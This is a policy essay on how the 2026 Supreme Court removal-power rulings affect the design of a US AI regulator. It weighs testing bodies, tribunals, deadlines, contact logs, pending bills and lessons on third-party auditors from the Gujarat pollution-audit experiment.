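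These signs won't reveal a regulator that already does what the government wants. At the Turkish central bank in the 2010s, the clues were that its decisions no longer followed its own inflation target and that it raised borrowing costs in odd ways without saying so. Outsiders could check whether an AI regulator applies its published tests in the same way to each developer, and whether it has begun to make important decisions through informal calls and unpublished letters.

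A warning is also useful only if someone has time to act on it. In Mexico, opponents of abolition had ten months to organize and still lost by the narrowest possible margin. Redrado had one day between the demand for his resignation and the decree dismissing him. He kept his job for three more weeks only because a judge was ready to rule at once.

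## What protection can US law still give an AI regulator?

For most of the past century, Congress could give the heads of US agencies some legal protection from the kind of dismissal Turkey's central bankers suffered. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for commissions that enforce the law against companies, but in a second ruling that day it let the Federal Reserve keep the protection. Anyone designing a federal AI regulator now has to work with both rulings.

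### From a postmaster to a trade commissioner

The Constitution lets Congress impeach officials but doesn't say when a president may dismiss them. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, although a law required it. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that he could do so, because presidents cannot carry out the laws alone and must be able to remove the people who act for them.

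Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the commission's work resembled a legislature's or a court's, so its members held none of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

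Later decisions narrowed the exception. In 1988 the Court conceded that the FTC had probably held some executive power even in 1935, and in 2020 it refused to extend the protection to an agency with a single director.

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) arose from Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter and the FTC's other Democrat in March 2025. He accused them of no misconduct and told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. A trial judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement under *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

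Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, so he did not think the case was close. He argued that voters can hold a president responsible only for officials the president can dismiss. He also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, since an agency free of the president's control may become more obedient to Congress.

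Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the Constitution also values stability and impartiality, and that presidents already had plenty of influence through budgets and the choice of a chair. She wrote that Congress had designed these commissions so that nobody could use them against political enemies or to reward allies.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but described the danger to companies more concretely than the dissent did. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile new rule from a second and prosecution for a new offence announced by a third. He wants courts to take all lawmaking and judging away from agencies. The FTC has asserted that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI laws, which Lawfare treats as an early sign of how the ruling may change the agency.

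### The exception for the Federal Reserve

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let Lisa Cook keep her seat during her lawsuit because the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. They rejected the government's argument that Trump had given her notice by posting "Cook must resign, now!!!" on social media.

Other parts of the ruling would help any official who displeases a president. Courts may review whether a president had proper cause to remove a governor, and may keep the governor in office during the review. Roberts wrote that the cause must be substantial, and that the key issue is whether the alleged misconduct shows the governor is unfit or is just an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable.

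The Court did not decide whether Cook committed fraud, whether the alleged fraud would be enough to remove her, or exactly what "cause" means. Trump may try again after giving her a chance to respond.

The Court declared the Fed's protection constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts placed the Fed in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. The founders kept the First Bank, chartered in 1791, out of the president's control, and their successors did the same with the Second.

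Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the *Slaughter* majority, dissented in *Cook*. She objected that the Court had settled a huge question that nobody had argued, and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. If enforcing the law against private parties is always executive power, it is hard to see why the Fed may do it independently. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception, whether all the Fed's regulatory powers really relate to monetary policy, and whether other agencies might also have exceptions. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majority opinions, so the two rulings together may be less stable than either looks alone. But only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Fed's protection is unconstitutional.

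An AI regulator might need a precedent from the founding era to claim the same exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for one when other officials claim protection. The closest may be the Mint Board of 1792, which checked the quality of the nation's coins and included the chief justice. Sotomayor cited it as an early example of partial independence. Roberts replied that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss, and that the president could also have removed the chief justice from the board.

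Congress might instead put the AI regulator inside the Fed. This is unpromising because, in a footnote in *Cook*, the Court declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. Kavanaugh also wanted to avoid destabilizing an institution on which the world economy already depends, and that reason would not apply to a new AI agency.

### What the ruling does to an independent licensing body

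In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The outline from Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an "independent oversight body". To get a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

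The outline never explained what would make the body independent of the president. The usual method is a commission whose members the president can remove only for cause. That protection will almost certainly fail after *Slaughter*, because a commission that refuses a company a licence is clearly enforcing the law against a private party. Congress could still create the commission, but the president could dismiss its members for licensing a critic's model. Wilf-Townsend therefore favours giving private auditors a larger role, though the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that a private body with real enforcement power would violate the Constitution's rules on appointing officers.

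As MacKenzie reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Blumenthal and Hawley's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead give the testing programme to the Department of Energy, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will.

Ignoring the ruling could make retaliation easier. When the Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the rest of the law in force. If Congress creates a powerful licensing commission because it expects the members to be independent, it could end up giving those powers to the president. Before the ruling, Point of Order's *An Outline of Congress's Interest in the Slaughter Case* (2025) argued for the opposite remedy, taking away the FTC's executive power and leaving its members protected. Congress could write a similar remedy into an AI law by providing that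 the licensing power lapses if a court strikes down the removal protection.

### A body that only tests and reports

The most promising legal basis for protection is a passage in *Slaughter* that every justice in the majority except Thomas joined. In it, Roberts accepted that some offices hold no executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case on campaign finance. *Buckley* distinguished the power to take people to court, which belongs to the executive, from powers to investigate and inform, which may just help Congress legislate. Roberts added that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its work.

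An AI testing body of this kind would examine models, publish the results and recommend standards. The president could not dismiss its leaders for an unwelcome finding. In June 2026, such a body could have tried Amazon's jailbreak on both Fable 5 and its competitors. The Commerce Department could still have issued its order, but the public could have judged the order without relying on Anthropic's tests.

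A testing body probably faces less legal risk than a licensing commission, but the risk depends on how its results are used. If a law barred any model without a passing score from the market, the testers would in effect be granting licences. It is less clear whether they could force a developer to hand over a model, since asking for one looks like investigation but fining a company that refuses looks like enforcement. Congress could leave enforcement to the Justice Department, but then a president could protect a friendly developer by doing nothing. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies that the ruling might affect, so even a body that mainly investigates may not be safe.

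The body would also have no power to stop a dangerous model. The executive branch controls security clearances, so a hostile president could keep the testers from seeing the intelligence behind a government claim.

### A tribunal for disputes

A specialised tribunal could hear developers' complaints that the government had blocked or excluded them without good reason, much as the US Tax Court hears taxpayers' disputes with the IRS. Tax Court judges serve 15-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. *Slaughter* left open whether protections like these are constitutional.

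Samuel Estreicher, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Slaughter, assesses several tribunal designs in *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He thinks the safest is a tribunal whose decisions are only advice until the parties accept them or a court hears the case afresh. But he admits this design might give companies less assurance of an independent decision and make it harder to recruit good people.

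Estreicher also proposes agencies that only decide cases, which would have to give up writing rules, imposing binding penalties and enforcing their own orders. He adds that presidents should be able to appoint a majority from their own party by the midterm elections of their first term. A president could then have a friendly majority within two years, but still couldn't dismiss a member over a particular ruling, because members would serve fixed terms.

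Either kind of tribunal would keep some distance between the president and individual cases, where retaliation happens. The legal risk is moderate. Sotomayor pointed out that, on the Court's own reasoning, executive agencies exercise executive power when they decide cases, so it is unclear why a tribunal should be exempt. Delay may be the bigger problem for a developer, which might have to win before the tribunal and then again in court while its model stayed off the market.

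### An office inside Congress

Congress could place AI testers in the legislative branch, where the Government Accountability Office (GAO) already audits federal agencies. The president cannot dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar AI office could test models and inspect the Commerce Department's files to check whether it treats developers alike.

But the office would have to leave all enforcement to others. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the GAO's head determine federal budget cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. An office that only advised Congress would face little legal risk, but one with mixed duties might end up in court. Trump tried to remove the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, too, even though she works within the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court has let her stay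 while she sues, without ruling on the merits.

An office in Congress would also depend on whichever party controls Congress. Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and a new majority stopped funding it in 1995.

### Protected funding

Giving an AI regulator its own income, as the Fed has, would protect it from budget cuts at little legal risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Fed.

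But guaranteed funding does not help much if the president chooses who spends it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau would not take its next payment. When Congress protects an agency's funding, it also gives up some of its power of the purse, which Gorsuch names as one of the main tools Congress still has for influencing presidents. Protected funding would therefore suit an independent testing body better than a licensing agency under presidential control.

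### Party balance and quorums

Congress can still regulate how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. It suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from outside the president's party.

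Suppose an AI commission has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and blocking a model takes four votes. The president's three allies cannot block a critic's model on their own. If the president dismisses the other two members, as Trump did at the FTC, the remaining three still lack the votes to block that model or any other.

The drawback is that the commission may be unable to block a dangerous model, including one from the president's friends. Requiring four votes to release a model instead would let a president hold up every developer by leaving seats empty. Presidents could also look for compliant nominees from the other party. They might argue in court that requiring an opposition vote restricts them as much as a ban on dismissals, since under *Slaughter* Congress may not impose officials on presidents who cannot work with them.

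The Bulwark described a cryptocurrency bill before Congress as a test of whether legislators will act to stop commissions from becoming one-party bodies.

### Civil service protection for the testers

Career staff usually have legal protection against arbitrary dismissal, which could help an engineer who refuses to change a test result. *Slaughter* did not directly address these employees or "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head. Older decisions still support protecting some of them, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the ruling to encourage arguments that they too fall under the president's removal power. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that his reasoning would also apply to inferior officers.

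A president might not need to win that argument, because the usual protections do not cover jobs that involve confidential policymaking. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that applied this exception to tens of thousands more positions. Congress could prevent this reclassification by stating in the law that model testing is technical work. It would also need to consider who hears appeals from dismissed staff. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears them now, but its own members have probably lost their protection against dismissal.

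Protected testers would still have no say over what happens to a model. Their chief could overrule them, and managers would find it harder to remove a tester who was careless or too close to a developer.

### What Congress has to bargain with

Congress would have to pass a law for nearly all of these protections, and a president who stood to lose power could veto it. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet, because Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back. That will make it hard to limit the export and procurement powers that the executive has already used against Anthropic.

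Congress has not yet granted a general power to license AI models, so a president who wants that power on a firm legal footing has to ask Congress for it. Congress could demand independent testers and voting rules in return. But the president has less reason to make that deal while export controls and informal pressure can achieve much the same result.

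## Which rules would make favouritism difficult under a politically controlled regulator?

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US president can probably dismiss the head of any federal body with the power to block an AI model. But Congress can still tell that official how to reach a decision, and courts can enforce those instructions. A loyalist who has to apply a published test, explain the result and defend it before a judge within weeks will find it harder to favour a friendly developer or punish a critical one without being noticed.

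### One threshold and one test

Suppose an oversight body publishes a threshold of 60 points on a test of hacking ability, and any model that reaches it needs strong safeguards before release. A model from Developer A, which has criticized the president, scores 62. A model from Developer B, whose founders donated to the president's campaign, scores 64. The body has to require strong safeguards for both, because both are over the threshold and B's model is, if anything, slightly more dangerous.

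The two developers could still get different results. If the body has also published a pass mark for safeguards, say blocking 95 percent of a standard set of attacks, it could approve B at 99 percent and refuse A at 80 percent. It could also let B supply its model to a few vetted security firms while refusing A a public launch, since far fewer people would have access to B's model. But it could not refuse A because officials distrust A's managers, unless its published criteria covered management and it had examined B's managers too.

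Test scores also vary from one run to the next, which gives officials a way to cheat that is hard to notice. Suppose A's model has a true score of 58, and single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. One run has about a 16 percent chance of reaching 60. If officials can run the test five times and count the highest score, the chance rises to 58 percent. If they have to average the five runs, it falls to about 1 percent. The body should fix the number of runs, and how it will combine them, before it tests anyone's model.

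The regulator can publish the threshold but keep the test questions secret, so that developers can't train a model on them. It could deposit a sealed copy of the test with a court beforehand. If a developer later complained that officials had made the test harder, a judge could compare the test it was given with the sealed copy.

All of this assumes a reasonable test exists. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Definitions are also slow to settle. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, there is still no agreed definition of the incidents companies must report. A crude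 test that applies to everyone still limits favouritism, though it will block some safe models and miss some dangerous ones.

### Reasons, hearings and a record of who called

Written reasons make it harder for officials to change their justification later. A careful official can leave out any sign of hostility, but would struggle to hide it if the law also required an explanation of why the most similar model got a different result. The regulator would have to publish reasons for its approvals as well, since favouritism would usually appear there.

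A hearing lets the company see the evidence and correct mistakes before a sanction takes effect. It works best if the person running it did not build the case or negotiate with the company. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon owed Anthropic such a chance, but a statute could guarantee it without years of litigation.

The regulator could also keep a public log of political contacts. Whenever someone from the White House, Congress or a minister's office contacted it about a particular developer or model, staff would record the person's name, the date and the request. The log should also include contacts from rival companies, which may have genuine safety concerns as well as a commercial interest in the regulator's decision.

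US law already requires officials in formal agency hearings to put private contacts from interested outsiders on the record. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that this rule covers the president and White House staff. Most AI decisions would not involve such a hearing, so Congress would have to extend the rule to cover them. A disclosure rule can't prevent unrecorded calls, but it makes hiding one a violation that a colleague can report.

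### What happens when the regulator stays silent?

Officials can hurt a developer by not answering its request to release a model. To prevent this, the rules can let the developer go ahead if the regulator has not decided by a deadline, say 30 days.

Under the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. It could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. Khan notes that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Eight days later, Anthropic published proposals that would let the government block or reverse a release. Rozenshtein adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted this power to come with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Each company's proposal presumably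 suits its own interests, so neither is neutral evidence about which approach works better.

Release by default also creates a new way to do favours. An official who wants to help a friend can let the deadline pass without signing anything. A government could also help the whole industry by leaving the testers short of staff. The body should therefore have to publish every missed deadline with an explanation, and keep the power to restrict the model later.

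Congress could instead let overdue cases go to a judge. Asterisk describes a bill that would let AI whistleblowers go directly to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided their complaint within 180 days. Decisions about frontier models would need a much shorter deadline. A hostile agency could still issue a badly reasoned refusal just before the deadline, but a court could then review it.

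### Lessons from film censorship

American judges have dealt with politically controlled licensing for decades, because cities and states used to license films, parades and newspaper racks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had been convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still overturned his conviction because the procedure could keep a lawful film off the screen for too long.

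The Court held that a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any restraint before the judge's decision must be brief, the decision must come promptly, and the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. A cinema owner may give up if a lawsuit costs more than the film will earn, so the rule requires the government to start the case.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court struck down a law that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion to refuse permits for newspaper racks. It reasoned that a newspaper might soften its coverage to keep its permit, even if the mayor never refused one. A frontier developer that needs permission for a new model every few months faces much the same pressure.

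It's far from certain that these rules apply to AI models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not its weights. It draws on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export licence in the 1990s to publish an encryption program. An appeals court treated the program's readable source code as speech, but did not extend that protection to the compiled version that only machines read. Weights seem more like the compiled version, though the ruling never became binding precedent.

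Mark and Scher, who support restricting dangerous models, expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with proper procedures even if models count as speech. The scheme's purpose would also matter. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that permits for events in city parks did not need the full *Freedman* procedure because the city did not judge what speakers would say. The Court still required clear standards that a court could enforce. Courts might treat a limit on a model's hacking ability similarly, but they would review a limit on its political answers much more strictly.

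Congress could write the *Freedman* rules into an AI law without waiting for courts to decide whether the Constitution requires them. It would have to adjust them for danger, because holding back a film for a month does little harm, while a model that is helping attackers can do a lot of damage in that time.

### The June 12 order under these rules

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a useful test case for deadlines. The law could have required written reasons within three days, a hearing within seven, and expiry after 14 unless a judge extended the order. Federal courts use the same 14-day limit for emergency restraining orders issued without hearing the other side.

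The government had helped test Fable, so before the release it would have had scores from the same published test for both Fable and rivals such as GPT-5.5.

When Amazon and the other companies called on Thursday, June 11, officials would have logged who called, who took the calls and whether any caller competed with Anthropic. Testers would have spent the night trying Amazon's technique on Fable and comparable models. Anthropic later ran such a comparison, but it had a stake in the result.

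Officials could still have acted on the evening of Friday, June 12, but the restriction would have had to match the danger. Amazon's jailbreak might have justified suspending Fable, or just its coding functions, for every user, but not restricting Mythos as well. If officials were really worried about one partner's links to China, they could have cut off that partner's access.

On Monday, June 15, Anthropic would have received the reasons for the order and the technical report behind them, so it would have known what it was supposed to fix. If GPT-5.5 had produced the same results, officials would have had to restrict it too, withdraw the order or identify a relevant difference. They might have found one, because Fable was the more capable model and a better jailbreak could have unlocked more dangerous abilities in it. That argument might well have persuaded a judge, but officials would have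 had to support it with evidence.

At the hearing on Friday, June 19, Anthropic could have presented its tests of other models, and the government's own testers could have said whether they thought the safeguards were adequate.

The order would have expired on Friday, June 26, unless the government had persuaded a judge to extend it. Lutnick lifted the last controls on June 30, so the time limit alone would have freed Fable only about four days sooner. The bigger change would have been that Anthropic got its models back by meeting conditions written in the order, instead of making secret promises under an open-ended threat. Commerce would also have needed new facts to reimpose the restrictions.

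A real emergency would justify skipping some of these steps at first. Suppose a hospital group had reported on Thursday night that attackers were using the jailbreak to shut down its computers. Officials should not have waited for overnight tests, and even a 90-minute warning might have been too long. They could have suspended the model the attackers were using and checked rival models afterwards. The deadlines for giving reasons, holding a hearing and letting the order expire would have started when officials issued it, so they would not have delayed it.

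Under the duty to treat models alike, an official who can't explain why one model is worse than another may restrict both to be safe. Millions of people could then lose useful products because of one weak report.

### How little the numbers can prove

Counting refusals can be an unreliable way to detect favouritism, because one developer could receive all of them by chance. Suppose an oversight body has received 12 submissions, including 4 from a developer that criticizes the government, and every refusal went to that developer. The table shows how often this would happen if the refusals fell on the 12 submissions at random.

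| Refusals, all to the critic | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ÷ 12 | 33% |
| 2 | 6 ÷ 66 | 9% |
| 3 | 4 ÷ 220 | 1.8% |

If 3 of the 12 submissions were refused at random, the chance that all three would belong to the critic is 1.8 percent (4 of 220 possible combinations), which looks suspicious. With two refusals the chance is 9 percent, which most researchers would not treat as evidence of anything. A single refusal can never be statistically convincing, even if it was made out of spite.

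Even the 1.8 percent figure is easy to overrate. If three developers had made four submissions each, and observers would have suspected bias whichever one got all the refusals, the relevant chance is 12 in 220, or about 5.5 percent. A fair regulator also wouldn't refuse models at random. It might refuse the critic more often because the critic builds the most capable models or submitted the same flawed model three times. And a regulator that wanted to hurt the critic could avoid leaving a pattern by approving three minor updates and blocking only the critic's most important launch.

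A reviewer would learn more by comparing individual decisions closely. In the earlier example, A scored 62 and B scored 64, and the body refused A because of weak safeguards. The reviewer would check whether the criteria mentioned safeguards before A applied, and whether the testers attacked both models equally hard. If they spent 200 hours trying to break A's safeguards and 20 hours on B's, the difference between 80 and 99 percent may be due more to the testers' effort than to the models. The reviewer would also check the log for who called the body between A's application and the refusal. This doesn't require a large sample, but it does require access to the files on both developers.

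### Bills before Congress

Several bills would let the government stop dangerous models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed safeguards. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and went to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is roughly a present or impending risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order first and a final order later. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the main protections, but the bill's text has some gaps.

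| Safeguard | What the bill provides | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | measures computing power, not ability |
| Same test | the secretary must apply published methods before a final order | only if the secretary has published any |
| Written reasons | a preliminary basis at first, a full factual finding for a final order | no comparison with similar models |
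| Notice | a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close | no minimum length |
| Hearing | a decision within 30 days of the request, with the burden on the secretary | the secretary can choose the hearing officer |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | any number of renewals, each with a new finding |
| Publication | final orders, renewals and rescissions | not provisional orders, which go to Congress |
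| Log of contacts | none for emergency orders | |

These limits would not have shortened the June ban, because a provisional order could have lasted until July 27. Anthropic could have asked Lutnick to rescind the order and received an answer within 14 days, but he would have been judging his own decision.

The bill is weakest on court review. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except for claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. Read narrowly, that exception does not cover a claim that one particular order punished a company for its speech, though judges are reluctant to assume that Congress has barred constitutional claims. Once the secretary issued a final order, a federal court in Washington would have to hear the case quickly, but the developer would normally have to prove that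 the order was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious" to have it overturned. Under *Freedman*, by contrast, the government has to go to court first and prove its case.

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was closer to *Freedman*. As Hadfield describes it, if an outside verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The newer bill is faster in an emergency. It would also require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

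A competing bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give a similar power to another department. Introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, it would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced systems. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a developer might face two departments with overlapping powers and different procedures.

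Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee later announced her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

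### Ways around the rules

Officials can formally comply with most of these rules and still show favouritism if they can keep the evidence secret. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer all the information behind a provisional order, but it does not specify what happens if some of that information is classified. A judge could read classified material privately, and lawyers with security clearances could challenge it for the company, but the executive branch can withdraw those clearances. Courts also tend to defer to the government on intelligence, as the appeals court did in Anthropic's case.

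Thresholds also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need a quarter of that in two years, and the law would no longer cover it. Congress would have to pass an amendment to lower the threshold. Letting officials lower it themselves would fix this, but they could then set it to catch a particular critic.

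Raising a threshold can also be a favour. The bill's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. If officials raised the revenue limit to $7 billion, a friendly company earning $6 billion would escape those duties. The bill makes this harder by requiring public consultation and a delay of at least 180 days. Khan also considers open consultation a protection against capture, because others can object to a change that suits the largest companies. Before the June executive order, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review designed with the companies under review would not be independent.

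Congress itself can also target a single company. The Constitution forbids it to punish a named person or company by statute, but courts interpret "punish" narrowly. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that banned the Russian company Kaspersky's software from federal computers, because it saw the ban as a security measure.

Finally, officials can pressure a developer outside the formal procedure. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with that "purpose or effect", so it might reach an informal request to delay a launch, if the developer were willing to sue. But it applies only when officials act because of such a risk. A future secretary could instead cite the risk of foreign military use, as Lutnick did,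 and call the order an ordinary export matter. Congress could extend the clause to every order that restricts a single developer's model, but it would then need an exception for genuine export cases, such as the sale of a model's weights to a hostile army.

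## Would auditors, US states or European regulators be harder to turn against a firm?

Most rules Congress could write would still leave federal officials deciding what happens to a model. Some reformers would rather move part of that work beyond the president's reach, to private auditors or the states. European regulators already have some power over the same companies. Auditors, states and European regulators would all face pressure from politicians who want a particular result and from developers seeking leniency.

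### A private layer between the president and the developer

A third-party auditor is a non-government body that checks a developer's safety practices or claims. In one version of this approach, the government sets standards and licenses auditors, who do the routine testing. Wilf-Townsend points out that politicians would get involved only occasionally, when a licence or grant came up for review. A president can dismiss an agency head by letter, but the law could require a formal process before anyone ended an auditor's contract.

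In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman proposes that accredited private testers measure a model's dangers, under standards from Congress and the Commerce Department's testing centre, and that elected officials decide what to do about them. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach. A reader commenting under the essay asks what would make an administration honour a measurement it dislikes, and nothing in the proposal would.

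Longer licences give officials less influence over auditors. Every auditor with a two-year licence has to please the licensing agency twice in a presidential term, whereas if licences last eight years and have staggered expiry dates, only about half of the auditors face renewal in any one term. But longer licences also let a bad auditor keep working for longer, a drawback that Wilf-Townsend acknowledges.

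A president could also attack an auditor without acting against its licence. Auditors have clients, security clearances and sometimes tax exemptions to lose. Some large law firms gave in to this kind of pressure in 2025, and an auditor with 20 employees would probably find it harder to resist.

How auditors are paid matters more for pressure from industry than for political pressure. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep that client for three more years. A critical report would lose it the client and $6 million. A false clean report has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business, so the expected cost is $2 million, or $4 million less than that of reporting honestly. If someone else assigned the auditor and paid it a fixed fee, it would not lose the client by reporting honestly.

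### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that this works comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report, but plants still shopped around for lenient ones. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

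Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. A random draw put 233 of them in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
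- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

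Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

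The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were less likely to file false reports under the new one, so the reform had not simply attracted more honest firms. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

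The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which part helped most. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. One reason for doubt is that Gujarat's regulator acted on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so plants had reason to fear an honest report. Another is that two good teams attacking the same AI model may find different flaws, whereas two laboratories measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. Repeat checks would work better for a fixed test of hacking ability than for a general judgment that a model is safe.

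The experiment also did not test political pressure, because the researchers ran the lottery themselves and had no quarrel with any plant. If developers no longer pay auditors directly, whoever handles the money gains power. If a federal agency assigned AI auditors and controlled the pool, a president could send the harshest auditor to a critic, or withhold fees from an auditor that cleared the critic's model. A public lottery and a fee set by law would prevent most of this.

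### The warning from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have long worked under something like Gujarat's old system. The companies and banks that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment was part of the problem. Griffin and Tang found that one rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

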